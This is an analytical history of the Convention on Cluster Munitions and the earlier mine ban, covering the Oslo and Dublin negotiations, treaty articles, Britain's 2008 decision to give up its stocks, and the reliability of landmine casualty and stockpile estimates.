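No other country had a comparable law when treaty negotiations began, but Norway imposed a moratorium in 2006, and Austria followed by early 2007. According to *Banning Evil*, both moratoriums suspended the use of artillery munitions with M85 submunitions for humanitarian reasons. These M85s had a self-destruct mechanism, and manufacturers were presenting weapons of this kind as the safe alternative.

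Austria's parliament banned cluster munitions in December 2007. Treaty negotiations were well advanced by then, so Austria expected an international ban to follow, whereas Belgium had acted without that assurance.

In June 2006 the German government adopted a technical standard, limiting its forces to cluster munitions with a dud rate below 1 per cent, the rate that FZ was trying to achieve. A government could meet such a standard by buying more reliable weapons, whereas the Norwegian moratorium required commanders to do without some of theirs. Hungary announced a moratorium on use in May 2007, at the second conference of the new treaty process. The promise was easy to make because a treaty would soon settle the matter.

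### Why the CCW did not negotiate

The CCW's members had agreed in 2003 on Protocol V, which deals with clearing unexploded weapons after a war but did not prohibit cluster munitions. In December 2005, Paul Huynen of the Belgian foreign ministry told the Chamber's defence committee that only about 30 of the 100 members had answered a questionnaire on how they applied humanitarian law to weapons that leave duds. In the talks, he said, the Holy See wanted a moratorium, while the EU's members preferred to discuss proper use and better reliability.

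Russia and China, which also spoke for other states, said there was no consensus for negotiations, or even for discussing restrictions on use. They wanted Protocol V to enter into force first, and its members then to meet and assess the results. This postponed any new rule for years.

The review conference opened in November 2006, three months after the war in Lebanon. Israel's use of cluster munitions in that war had greatly increased public concern. About 25 states supported a call for a new agreement, but others held back. In *convention sur les armes classiques produisant des effets traumatiques*, the French deputy Lignières-Cassou complained that France had preferred to emphasise Protocol V, which entered into force during the conference. The members agreed only to hold another meeting of experts in 2007.

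On the last day of the CCW conference, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would invite willing governments to Oslo to start work on a treaty. He did not have to prove that the CCW could never succeed, because a determined minority had just shown that it could delay progress there indefinitely.

### From Oslo to Dublin

Forty-nine states met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 of them accepted a declaration promising to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania did not accept it because they wanted to keep the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

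Like "grave dangers" in the General Assembly's 1993 resolution on mine exports, this phrase was vague. It could cover every cluster munition or only the worst. In *convention sur les armes classiques produisant des effets traumatiques*, the French government answered a written question by Cinieri by referring to the types "most dangerous" to civilians. The vagueness let France, Germany and Britain join at the start, but it postponed the main dispute.

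A core group consisting of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See organised the next meetings:

- **Lima, May 2007.** Governments discussed a first draft. More than 20 additional states joined the process, including Laos, one of the countries with the most unexploded submunitions.
- **Vienna, December 2007.** Attendance rose to 138 states, although many had not committed themselves to a ban.
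- **Wellington, February 2008.** Several states that owned cluster munitions, among them France, Germany, Japan and Britain, demanded exceptions and a clause on joint operations. The organisers attached these proposals to the draft as a separate collection and sent the draft itself forward unchanged.
- **Dublin, 19 to 30 May 2008.** The final conference had 107 full participants. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in Wellington could take part in decisions.

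The growing support also affected the CCW. In November 2007 its members agreed to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, which they had refused to do a year before. They did not agree that it should be a ban.

The Dublin conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, as the rules of the 1997 Oslo mine conference had, but neither conference needed one. The chairman, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, negotiated the disputed articles in small groups and presented a complete text on 28 May. Governments had to accept or reject it as a whole, because reopening one compromise would have endangered the others. Britain announced the same day that it would give up its remaining cluster munitions, and the conference formally adopted the text on 30 May. The United States, Russia and China did not attend.

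### Five conditions for an exclusion

Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions that dispense smoke, flares or radar decoys, those that produce electrical effects, and those designed only for air defence. It also excludes weapons that meet all of five further conditions. The SMArt 155 in the table helps illustrate these conditions. It is a German artillery shell whose submunitions descend slowly while sensors search the ground for a vehicle.

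| Condition | M26 rocket | FZ's 70 mm rocket | SMArt 155 shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | no (644) | yes (8) | yes (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | no | no | yes |
| Each detects and attacks a single target | no | no | yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | no | probably | yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | no | not described | yes |
| **Result** | banned | banned | not covered |

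The first three conditions deal with the area effect. A weapon that releases two heavy submunitions, each designed to find one tank, does not spread explosions across a field. The last two conditions deal with duds, and deactivation is the back-up if self-destruction fails.

The weight condition alone rules out the exemption that Belgian industry had wanted, because eight submunitions of over four kilograms each would weigh more than 32 kilograms, far more than an entire 70 mm rocket. Lacroix's number appears in the treaty, whether or not the negotiators took it from the same Norwegian source, but it no longer protected the weapon he was defending. Meeus was too pessimistic on this point, since 107 governments adopted a rule at least as strict for that rocket as the Belgian law.

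Negotiators did not include a maximum failure rate, although several governments favoured 1 per cent. Such a limit would have let each army rely on its own tests, and tests of the M26 had given widely differing rates. An inspector can more easily check whether a weapon has the five required features. But a weapon that has them stays legal even if it performs badly in combat, and its owner does not have to prove that it performs well.

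The drafting method did much to keep the exclusion narrow. In the CCW, a cluster munition was lawful until every member agreed to restrict it, so critics had to prove the harm of each type. The draft that went to Dublin reversed this burden. It defined cluster munitions to include practically all of them and left a sub-paragraph blank for possible exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording, explain why that weapon would not harm civilians in the same way, and win over the other delegations. If they could not agree on any exclusion, the ban would cover every weapon that fit the definition.

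This procedural decision was not neutral. States with large stocks complained in Wellington that the organisers were treating their proposals as attachments. The complaint had some merit, because many of the other participants owned no cluster munitions and would lose nothing. But armies had the test data and records of use, so it was reasonable to ask them for the evidence. The owners of sensor-fused shells made their case successfully, while those who relied on self-destruct mechanisms alone did not, partly because of what deminers had found in Lebanon.

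### Joint operations with non-members

Article 1 forbids members to assist anyone in an act that the treaty prohibits. Allies of the United States worried about how this would apply to joint operations. An officer might help plan an air campaign in which American aircraft dropped cluster bombs, or a platoon under fire might call for air support without knowing what the aircraft carried. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and others demanded a clause to protect their soldiers from prosecution. American officials warned from outside the conference that without such a clause, the treaty could obstruct even joint disaster relief by ships carrying cluster munitions.

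Critics of the clause, including the Cluster Munition Coalition, feared that members would give up the weapon but help an ally use it. They also pointed out that the Mine Ban Treaty bans assistance without such a clause, and that NATO had continued to function. But cluster munitions pose a more difficult problem than mines because ground troops often depend on another country's aircraft and artillery at short notice.

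The resulting Article 21 has two parts that pull in different directions. Members must encourage other states to join, tell their allies about their obligations, and make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. But "notwithstanding" Article 1, members and their soldiers may take part in military operations with states that might use them. The article then lists what a member still may not do:

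- develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions
- itself stockpile or transfer them
- itself use them
- expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions

The last item still permits a good deal. A platoon commander who asks for air support and leaves the choice of bomb to the American pilot has not broken it. The list also omits assistance, so one can argue that the article permits help that Article 1 would otherwise forbid, such as refuelling an aircraft loaded with cluster bombs. The opposing reading is that the article protects a soldier's presence in a joint operation but not deliberate help with a prohibited act. This second reading fits the treaty's purpose better, and it would make little sense to require a state to discourage its ally from using cluster munitions while allowing it to help the ally use them.

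Belgium's statements show how a government can hold the strict reading and still accommodate its allies. The Monitor quotes the foreign minister telling the Senate in 2009 that Belgium would neither use cluster munitions nor assist other states with a view to using them. In a leaked American cable from December 2008, a senior Belgian official says that use by non-signatories is not a "Belgian matter", and that Belgium could accept it during a joint mission. The two positions are compatible only if accepting an ally's attack can be separated from contributing to it.

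Transit caused a similar difficulty. In 2011 the foreign ministry said that Belgian law prohibited licences for moving cluster munitions through the country. The same year the finance minister said that these laws applied only to Belgian forces, not to allied troops and equipment moving under NATO rules, and that customs did not always know what a shipment contained. American cluster munitions could therefore cross Belgium without a licence.

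### A method used for the second time

The organisers deliberately followed the Ottawa process, and many of the same governments and campaigners took part in both.

| | Mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| CCW conference falls short of a ban | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| Invitation to negotiate elsewhere | October 1996, Canada | November 2006, Norway |
| Preparatory conferences | Vienna, Bonn, Brussels | Oslo, Lima, Vienna, Wellington |
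| Condition for voting at the final conference | Brussels declaration | Wellington declaration |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| From invitation to text | 11 months | 18 months |

Fewer countries had acted on their own against cluster munitions than against mines before treaty efforts began. More than 25 governments had suspended mine exports before Canada issued its invitation. When the Oslo conference opened, one country had banned cluster munitions by law, only a few had limited their use, and there had been no similar series of export moratoria. Most of these measures restricted a country's own army, so they went further than export suspensions, but they were too rare to show that most governments were ready for a ban. Norway could risk holding the conference partly because the mine treaty had already shown that a group of states could write a ban without the major powers.

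Ninety-four states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008, fewer than the 121 that signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The convention needed only 30 ratifications to enter into force, ten fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty, but took five months longer to do so.

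## The United Kingdom's 2008 decision to give up cluster munitions

In December 2006 the British government still planned to keep its oldest cluster munitions until the mid-2010s. On 28 May 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up every type Britain had, against the wishes of his defence chiefs. Britain had more at stake than Belgium or Austria because its forces had fired these weapons in Kosovo and Iraq and expected to go on fighting alongside American forces that still had them.

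### "Dumb" and "smart" weapons

During the invasion of Iraq the armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, defended cluster bombs on legal grounds. In Hansard (2003) he calls them a legal weapon with a legitimate role "that cannot be effectively performed by other means". A month later he gave MPs the official failure rates, again in Hansard:

- BL755 aircraft bomb: 6 per cent
- M26 rocket: 5 to 10 per cent
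- the Army's extended-range artillery shell: at most 2 per cent

That July an MP asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. Ingram answered that it had made none. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011), a critical study of British practice, reprints the exchange. The ministry could, however, say how often its submunitions failed.

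By the end of 2006 the government had divided its cluster munitions into "dumb" weapons, which it would withdraw, and "smart" ones, which it would keep. A memorandum by the Ministry of Defence (2007) shows how quickly the government brought the withdrawal forward. On 4 December 2006 ministers promised to withdraw the dumb types by the middle of the next decade, and eleven days later they were considering an earlier date. On 22 February 2007, the day the Oslo conference opened, Sir John Stanley asked in Parliament why the withdrawal should take until 2015, given what had happened in Lebanon. Britain accepted the Oslo declaration the next day. On 20 March the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, withdrew the dumb types with immediate effect.

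The withdrawal covered the M26 rocket and the RBL 755, a version of the aircraft bomb. Hewson (2007), in *Cluster weapons ban leaves gap in UK inventory*, gives the number of bombs, and the blogger Postman Patel (2007), in *UK MOD announce scrapping of "Dumb" cluster bombs*, gives the number of rockets:

- 43,200 rockets × 644 submunitions = 27,820,800
- 3,650 bombs × 147 submunitions = 536,550
- total: about 28.4 million submunitions

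The blog is a weak source, but the total fits the ministry's estimate, reported by DefenceTalk, that it would destroy 28 million. At Ingram's failure rates, the Army would have left between 1.4 and 2.8 million duds if it had fired all the rockets.

Browne told Parliament that Britain should keep civilian casualties to a minimum, and that modern wars were largely about "winning hearts and minds". He also claimed that Britain was the first world power to give up dumb cluster bombs, according to the BBC report reposted in *UK Bans Dumb Cluster Bombs*.

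The two remaining weapons were an artillery shell that released Israeli-designed M85 submunitions and the CRV-7, a rocket for Apache helicopters that released M73 submunitions. The M85 could not pick out a target and qualified as "smart" only because it had a self-destruct mechanism. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK MOVES CLOSER TO CLUSTER BOMB BAN* (2007) objected at once that the same submunitions had failed in huge numbers in Lebanon. The case for the M73 rested partly on its use in direct fire, in which the helicopter crew shoots at a target it can see.

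In June 2007 the Labour MP Martin Caton proposed an early day motion, which MPs use to put an opinion on record, usually without a debate. Its text, in UK Parliament's *M85 Cluster Submunitions* (2007), cites Human Rights Watch evidence of unexploded M85s in Basra, where British forces had used them in 2003.

### Pressure before the conference

*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) gives the fullest account of what followed. John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, attended the negotiations and interviewed more than 90 people for the history. Norway paid for it, which may have influenced how he describes Norway's opponents.

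Britain belonged to a loose group of about 15 governments, many of them American allies, that called themselves the Like-minded. They wanted exceptions, a clause on joint operations, and transition periods during which they could keep using banned weapons. They had hoped that the CCW might produce a more modest agreement, but by April 2008 even they could see that its prospects were poor.

Brown had said in a major speech in November 2007 that Britain aimed to ban cluster munitions that caused "unacceptable harm" to civilians. Campaigners could now compare what British diplomats did with what the prime minister had promised. They also had leverage because Oxfam and Amnesty International were working closely with ministers on a proposed Arms Trade Treaty, and Oxfam thought that obstruction over cluster munitions would damage Britain's credibility as a leader on that treaty.

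On 30 January 2008 campaigners and sympathetic parliamentarians had breakfast with three cabinet ministers in the office of the Foreign Secretary, David Miliband. Browne insisted that the armed forces needed the M85. But the visitors left believing that the government wanted to join the eventual treaty, and so might give up a weapon rather than stay outside.

Just before the Dublin conference, the campaigners commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 British adults. Nearly 80 per cent thought Britain should support a treaty banning cluster bombs, and half said they would be very disappointed if it did not adopt one. On 19 May, the opening day, *The Times* printed a letter from several retired generals, among them Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. The idea for the letter came from Simon Conway, the director of the campaigning group Landmine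 Action. But the signatories had commanded troops in the field, and ministers could no longer say that military opinion was unanimous.

### Ten days in May

| Date | In Britain | In Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Generals' letter appears | Conference opens |
| 21 May | Brown orders a review of the M85 and M73 | Talks on the definition continue |
| 22 May | Labour loses a by-election | A draft definition covers both weapons |
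| 23 May | | Nearly 60 speakers oppose transition periods |
| 27 May | Officials tell the press that all types may go | Negotiators settle a British worry about the CRV-7 |
| 28 May | Brown gives up all types | The chairman presents the full text |

According to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), Downing Street said on 21 May that Brown had asked the ministry to assess the remaining munitions "to ensure that there is no risk to civilians". No explosive submunition could meet that standard if the ministry took it literally. The wording may have been imprecise, but it made it very hard to publish a verdict in favour of the M85.

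British diplomats were still trying to limit the treaty's effect on Britain. On 23 May, the conference discussed transition periods, which would have let Britain sign while it looked for a replacement for the M73. The British diplomats supported a Swiss suggestion to wait until the definition was clearer, then asked for a mediator to continue the discussion informally. Venezuela answered that 80 per cent of the conference would not even contemplate a transition period, and delegates applauded.

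Britain had more success with a technical point about the CRV-7 rocket. The rocket can carry other warheads, and Britain feared that a clause on bomblets scattered from aircraft dispensers would ban the entire system. Negotiators excluded self-propelled bomblets from that clause, so Britain lost one type of warhead but could keep the rocket.

By 27 May, well-placed sources had told *The Guardian* that the government was prepared to give up both weapons despite military opposition (republished by Common Dreams, 2008). Brown announced the decision the next day. He said Britain could help "break the log jam" (The Independent, *Brown scraps all UK cluster bombs*). On 9 June an official, Cooke (2008), told MPs that Britain had already withdrawn all its cluster munitions from service, including the M85 (*Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*). The munitions still had to be destroyed,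 and the convention allowed eight years for this.

The announcement covered only British weapons. The United States also kept cluster munitions at bases in Britain, and Borrie calls these a headache for British policymakers. Once the convention bound Britain, whether it could keep hosting them depended on how strictly it read Article 21, the clause on joint operations.

### Why the government gave way

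The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the government's public claims about humanitarian standards made it hard to reject the treaty, and that the prospect of praise drew it towards joining. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) develops the argument about praise and applies it to the early growth of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

The British record fits the first half of this quite well. In 2003 Ingram defended cluster munitions as lawful, which no number of duds could disprove. From 2007 ministers defended the M85 as safer for civilians, and battlefield evidence disproved that claim. Brown's speech and his order of 21 May raised the standard further. The timing is harder to explain, because campaigners had pointed out the contradiction in March 2007 and the government tolerated it for another 14 months.

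There is also some evidence that the prospect of praise influenced Brown. He presented the decision as British leadership, and 4NI's *UK Backs 'Decommissioning' Of Cluster Bombs* (2008) reports that after the talks he called the agreement "in line with British interests and values". Caton, who had criticised the government a year before, proposed a new motion on 3 June that applauded it, printed as UK Parliament's *Treaty To Ban Cluster Munitions* (2008). This does not prove that Brown acted to win praise, because any prime minister would have described the decision this way once he had made it.

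The weapons' limited military value made them easier to give up, but it cannot explain why the government did so when its own military advisers wanted to keep them. British forces had taken the CRV-7 with its M73s to Afghanistan but never fired it in combat, according to a text on DefenceTalk from shortly before the conference. In June 2025 a government minister, Lord Collins, told the House of Lords that giving up cluster munitions "does not constrain UK military capability" (Parallel Parliament, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025). His statement calls for some caution, since he was defending government policy and pointed to alternatives that Britain had developed since 2008. The journalist Colin Brown reported in *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (2008) that the prime minister had overruled the military advisers.

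The prime minister's domestic troubles explain the decision less well than they first seem to. Labour lost the Crewe and Nantwich by-election, where it had held a majority of 7,000, on 22 May. Brown had ordered the review a day earlier, so the defeat cannot have prompted it, although Borrie describes foreboding in Downing Street before the vote. The poll showed that people disliked cluster bombs, but it did not show that they would change their vote over them. Most likely, the troubles made the government less willing to face a week of headlines about Britain walking out of a humanitarian treaty.

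Fear of isolation fits the timing of Britain's decision much better. During the first week, members of the Like-minded group began to settle their own concerns separately, and France announced that it would give up its M26 rockets. By the evening of 23 May, the draft definition of a cluster munition included both British weapons, and a large majority had rejected any delay, so Britain could no longer sign the treaty and keep the M85.

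Britain could have stayed out of the treaty, as the United States did. But as Petrova argues, a government that had promised to ban harmful cluster munitions could not easily explain refusing to join such a ban in order to keep the M85. Britain probably acted when it did because it was isolated, and chose to join because of its earlier promises. Article 21 also mattered, because British officials cared at least as much about working with American forces as about either weapon. Without that clause, Brown might have faced a much harder choice. The advice ministers received between 21 and 28 May would be the best test of this explanation. Campaigners' recollections are weaker evidence, because campaigners had a strong motive to believe their pressure had worked.

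### The effect on other allies

Much of the deadlock had gone before Brown's announcement, although reporters at the time credited him with rescuing the talks. Puehler (2008), in *At an international conference in Dublin*, wrote that a breakthrough came after the announcement, and The Daily Star's *Cluster Bombs Ban text agreed after British move* called the announcement a dramatic bid to break the deadlock. The order of events is right, but the core of the definition had already been ready for six days, and transition periods had no realistic chance after 23 May. O'Ceallaigh, the conference chairman, had always meant to have a complete text by the middle of the second week, because the conference had to finish by lunchtime on Friday, before a Céline Dion concert in the same stadium.

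France did not need the British example either. Its defence ministry had reviewed France's cluster munitions during 2007 and concluded that most were of limited use. French officials had then worked with Norway to include a weight limit in the definition of cluster munitions that would let France keep a missile for attacking runways.

If British policy affected the definition, the statement of 21 May is more likely to have done so. It came a day before the draft went to O'Ceallaigh and suggested that Britain would not fight to the end for the M85. Borrie thinks the statement added to a general sense of progress but that its effect is impossible to measure.

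The announcement of 28 May could still have influenced whether governments accepted the finished text. More than 70 states spoke in favour that day, including some that had asked for broad exceptions, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008). Before the conference, the core group and the campaigners had thought British support would make it easier for the rest of the Like-minded to join, although they did not think it essential. This is plausible, because officials in other allied governments would have found it harder to argue that their alliance with the United States ruled out the treaty once Britain had accepted it.

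Japan is the country where Britain's decision might have made the difference, since it had backed the delay on transition periods and faced a similarly difficult choice. But Japanese ministers received the complete text and the news of Britain's decision on the same day, and either could have persuaded them. Evidence that the Japanese government changed its delegation's instructions because of Brown would support a causal claim far better than the timing does.

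## Casualty figures and events that moved governments

The dispute over mines was about how many people they killed and maimed, unlike the later British dispute over how often the M85 submunition failed to explode. Nobody had accurate casualty figures, and those that campaigners and governments quoted before 1997 came from a few hospitals, a study of one country, and estimates by officials in Washington.

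### The Red Cross hospitals

The best early records came from hospitals that the ICRC ran for people wounded in war. *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (Coupland and Korver, 1991) reviewed the files of 757 mine patients in two of these hospitals. It counted injuries, operations, blood transfusions and lasting disabilities to establish what mines did to the body and how much surgery the wounds required.

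Coupland's 1997 Red Cross booklet, *Assistance for Victims of Anti-Personnel Mines*, sorts 720 patients injured by mines by type of wound. About 30 per cent had stepped on a buried mine, which usually tears off the foot or leg and drives debris into the other leg, the genitals and the arms. Half had fragment wounds from tripwire-type mines. Another 5 per cent were handling a mine when it exploded, and the surgeons could not classify the rest.

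A larger sample followed from Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*. By then the ICRC's database held 17,414 war wounded from five hospitals, which treated casualties of the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Detailed records existed for 3,264 people injured by mines:

- 1,284 lost one leg to amputation (39.3 per cent)
- 110 lost both legs (3.4 per cent)
- 143 died in hospital (the article gives this as 3.8 per cent, but it works out at 4.4)
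- 1,057 were women, boys under 16 or men over 50 (32.4 per cent)

These figures are reliable for the people they describe, all of whom lived long enough to reach a surgeon. According to Coupland's booklet, only a quarter of mine patients arrived within six hours of the explosion, and 15 per cent travelled for more than three days. The ICRC's *Basic Facts* adds that ICRC surgeons assumed up to half of all victims died at the scene within minutes.

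Estimating the total number of mine victims from hospital records meant guessing what share of them the hospitals treated. Coupland and Russbach put it at "probably less than 10%" for Afghanistan. In 1992, when refugees began to return there, the ICRC's hospitals in Pakistan were admitting about 100 mine patients a month. If that was 10 per cent of the total, mines were injuring or killing 1,000 Afghans a month, and if it was 5 per cent, 2,000. The hospital records could not show which estimate was closer, and the two differ by 12,000 people a year.

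The ICRC also tried to register mine incidents directly. Between January 1995 and November 1996 it recorded 9,384 casualties in more than 40 countries, or about 4,900 a year. Of these, 1,568 had died. Coupland was certain that the register held only a small minority of all victims but did not claim to know what proportion.

Hospital records did not fit well with the campaign's claim, also made by the State Department, that mine casualties were mostly women and children. These groups made up only 27 per cent of the ICRC's mine patients, while men aged 15 to 50 made up 69 per cent. But many of those men were civilians. One study that Coupland cites found that only 27 per cent of the males injured in Cambodia had been engaged in military activity. Giannou (1997), in *Antipersonnel landmines*, reconciles much of this by distinguishing casualties during the fighting, who in most wars are mostly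 soldiers, from those afterwards, who are nearly all civilians and deminers.

### Cambodia in 1991

The campaign started with a study of one country, before anyone had published a worldwide estimate. In September 1991, Asia Watch, which later became part of Human Rights Watch, and Physicians for Human Rights published *Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War*, an investigation of mine injuries. According to Physicians for Human Rights' *Cambodia*, the study found that some 35,000 Cambodians had lost limbs to mines, and it contained the first call for a comprehensive ban.

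The study also estimated how fast the number was growing. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that "at least" 6,000 Cambodians lost limbs in 1990 and almost as many bled to death. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), an article published by the ICRC, cites the same study but gives "as many as" 6,000 amputations. The two accounts differ on whether 6,000 was a minimum or a maximum, a discrepancy that easily arises when an estimate is repeated from source to source.

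The total is more believable than the yearly rate because amputees can still be counted years later, and many go to workshops for artificial legs. Later figures stayed close to it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported 36,000 people disabled by mines in a population of 8.5 million, or one in 236. *Cambodia land of mines and amputees*, published in Deseret News two years later, gave the same ratio. Six years at 6,000 amputations a year would account for all of Cambodia's amputees, but the war had lasted much longer. Either 1990 was an unusually bad year or the reported rate was too high. By 1993 doctors were reporting 200 new amputees a month, or 2,400 a year.

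Whatever its errors, the study had an effect before the State Department published its first worldwide estimate in 1993. Physicians for Human Rights, Human Rights Watch and four other organisations founded the ICBL in 1992, and Congress suspended American mine exports that October.

### From 1,200 a month to 26,000 a year

On 13 May 1994, at the first congressional hearing on mines, Senator Leahy said mines killed or maimed at least 1,200 people every month, which comes to at least 14,400 a year. The Los Angeles Times report on the hearing, *Leftover Land Mines Pose Huge Risk*, gives no source for his monthly figure, and its origin remains unclear.

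Two higher figures date from 1994. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* gives the organisation's estimate of 2,000 casualties a month, or 24,000 a year, based on field data from the ICRC and other humanitarian groups. The best-known figure, 26,000 a year, came from the U.S. State Department's *Hidden Killers*, a report to Congress.

Lawrence Machabee, a Marine colonel on exchange at the State Department, played a central part in that report. In *An Interview with Colonel Lawrence Machabee, USMC* (Hager, 1997), he explained that he and his colleagues had compiled statistics from the ICRC, American and foreign government agencies, and non-governmental organisations. The State Department's figure rested partly on the same data as the ICRC's, so it was not independent confirmation.

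The figure of 26,000 victims a year probably began as a round guess of 500 a week, since 500 times 52 is exactly 26,000. Similarly, 24,000 is exactly 2,000 a month for 12 months. Multiplying the weekly guess made it look more precise than it was. Goose then converted the yearly total into a new victim every 20 minutes for his readers.

By August 1995, Reuters was giving a yearly toll of 26,000 in its report on the Senate's vote for Leahy's own moratorium on mine use. The toll given in American reporting had risen by 80 per cent in 15 months, without any evidence that mines had become deadlier. The earlier figure of "at least 1,200 a month" does not strictly contradict the higher one, but senators who heard both could reasonably have thought the problem was growing very fast.

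The true toll could have been near 24,000 or 26,000 a year in the early 1990s. The Cambodian estimate for 1990, taken at face value, gives nearly 1,000 amputations and deaths a month, and the Afghan hospital figures for 1992, with the 10 per cent assumption, give another 1,000. Those two countries alone would have produced the ICRC's figure of 2,000 a month. But the estimates come from different years, each depends on a guess about people no doctor saw, and Cambodia's toll had fallen by 1994.

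Machabee himself thought in 1997 that yearly casualties had dropped to about half the 1993 level, or 13,000, but the State Department kept using the old figure. Inderfurth repeated at a September 1998 briefing that mines killed or maimed an estimated 26,000 people a year (*Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million*, 1998). At the same briefing, Eric Newsom, who had led the American delegation in Oslo, said that Afghanistan and Cambodia had cut their casualty rates by two-thirds.

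### 110 million buried mines

The count of buried mines was much less reliable than the count of victims, because hospitals could at least count their patients, while minefield maps were mostly missing or out of date.

At an ICRC symposium in Montreux in April 1993, 60 officers, doctors, diplomats and deminers used an estimate of 100 to 200 million active mines in at least 27 countries. Patrick Blagden, the UN's demining expert, favoured the top of that range. But in Senate testimony in May 1994, he said deminers had removed 65,000 to 80,000 mines, about one-thousandth of the world's total. That implies a total of only 65 to 80 million.

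The State Department estimated that there were 80 to 110 million mines, though *Developing Technology for Humanitarian Landmine Clearing Operations* (Moteff, 1997), a report for Congress, gives the range as 85 to 108 million. Machabee rounded the estimate to 100 million mines in 67 countries. In August 1995, the Los Angeles Times carried Reuters's figure of 110 million in 62 countries. The famous 110 million was therefore the top of an official range, quoted without the lower end. When a reporter asked in 1998 why the estimate had changed so much, Newsom answered that people had been making "best guesses based on very little hands-on knowledge and experience" (Porth, 1998, *Lower, "Realistic" Estimate of Embedded Landmines Is Published*).

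Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban, had already gone further. On 29 November 1997, four days before the signing ceremony in Ottawa, he called the claim of over 100 million mines in more than 70 countries a fiction. He wrote that nobody knew the number and that it did not matter, because a square kilometre of Angolan farmland is useless to a farmer whether it holds ten mines or ten million. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, had met an extreme case of land abandoned over a few mines in Mozambique in 1996. Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999) describes how about 10,000 people had left a village because they thought it was mined. The deminers found four mines in three months of work there.

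In September 1998 the State Department lowered its worldwide landmine estimate to 60 to 70 million. According to Landmine Monitor, researchers re-examined 12 heavily mined countries, compared the results with older UN figures, and used the percentage difference to adjust the world total. This gave 59.7 to 69.4 million, a more precise range than the method could support.

The new total may still have been far too high, because estimates for countries outside the 12 case studies could contain larger errors than those for countries inside. Egypt, which was outside, had been listed with 23 million mines, more than any other country, until a survey suggested that the count included all its unexploded munitions. Historical records pointed to about 2 million mines, though Landmine Monitor cautions that nobody could confirm either figure. In Kuwait, also outside the 12, officials had expected 7 million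 mines, but the clearance teams' final count was 1.7 million.

The estimated number of new mines laid each year also mattered to the case for a ban rather than a bigger demining budget. Goose, using UN figures, wrote that deminers had removed about 100,000 mines in a year while armies laid 2.5 million new ones. At that rate, only a halt to laying could help. But Machabee thought in 1997 that armies were laying only about 100,000 a year, and the State Department concluded in 1998 that deminers were probably removing more mines than armies laid. Part of the change may have been real, since several wars had ended, but a fall from 2 million or more to 100,000 within about three years is hard to believe unless the first figure was badly wrong.

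The inflated totals helped raise money. American spending on demining rose from $9 million in 1993 to more than $44 million in 1997, and Machabee credited *Hidden Killers* with drawing attention to the problem. But he complained that it had given some people in the field a "false sense" of having hard numbers, and that some organisations kept quoting the old figures to protect their funding. Machabee had a stake in this, because he wanted the public to credit American demining programmes with the improvement. Newsom argued that donors had become more willing to pay once the problem looked small enough to solve, so a figure of 110 million may have discouraged some of the help it was meant to attract.

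Household surveys were a better way to measure the damage, and researchers were using them before the treaty. *Social cost of land mines in four countries* reports one conducted in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. At each site, teams of five to eight interviewers visited neighbouring houses until they had reached a set number, asking about injuries, medical costs and lost income. Such a survey reaches families whose injured relative never saw a hospital, but it is slow and cannot produce a global figure.

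### Casualties from duds

Submunition casualties were hard to identify in any of these statistics because records often listed every explosion after a war as a mine accident. Machabee noticed the problem in 1997, when better reporting began to show that other unexploded weapons had caused casualties blamed on mines.

Landmine Action's *Global survey 2003–2004* (2005) shows that little had changed by the time the cluster munition campaign was under way. The British campaigning group and its German and Canadian partners had 31 researchers collect existing data on 88 countries and territories from governments, charities and the press, without doing fieldwork. In many countries, the researchers found accidents recorded under "mines" although the circumstances pointed to a dud shell or bomb.

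Casualties in Kosovo were better documented. NATO aircraft dropped cluster bombs there in 1999, and a large clearance effort followed. From the beginning of 2001 to August 2004, unexploded ordnance caused over 80 per cent of the casualties and mines caused the rest. The figure for unexploded ordnance includes every kind of dud, from grenades to aircraft bombs, so it cannot be used to count the people hurt by submunitions.

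The confusion overstated the case against mines and obscured the case against cluster munitions. But Landmine Action pointed out that records of "blocked" land could also exaggerate the effect of ordinary duds, since villagers often work around them. It thought submunitions were more likely than other duds to keep people off their land, and often more likely to explode when touched.

### Wars, a princess and the order of events

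A focusing event is a war, death or disaster that suddenly puts a problem on the political agenda. It can only have caused decisions that came after it.

| Event | Decisions already taken | Decisions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diana visits Angola, January 1997 | Belgian ban; British support for a ban; Axworthy's invitation | Brussels declaration, June 1997 |
| Diana dies, 31 August 1997 | Brussels declaration, with 97 governments | Oslo text, September; 121 signatures, December |
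| Cluster bombing of Kosovo, 1999 | none on cluster munitions | CCW expert group, 2001; Protocol V, 2003 |
| Cluster strikes in Iraq, 2003 | CCW expert group | campaign launched, November 2003; Belgian ban, 2006 |
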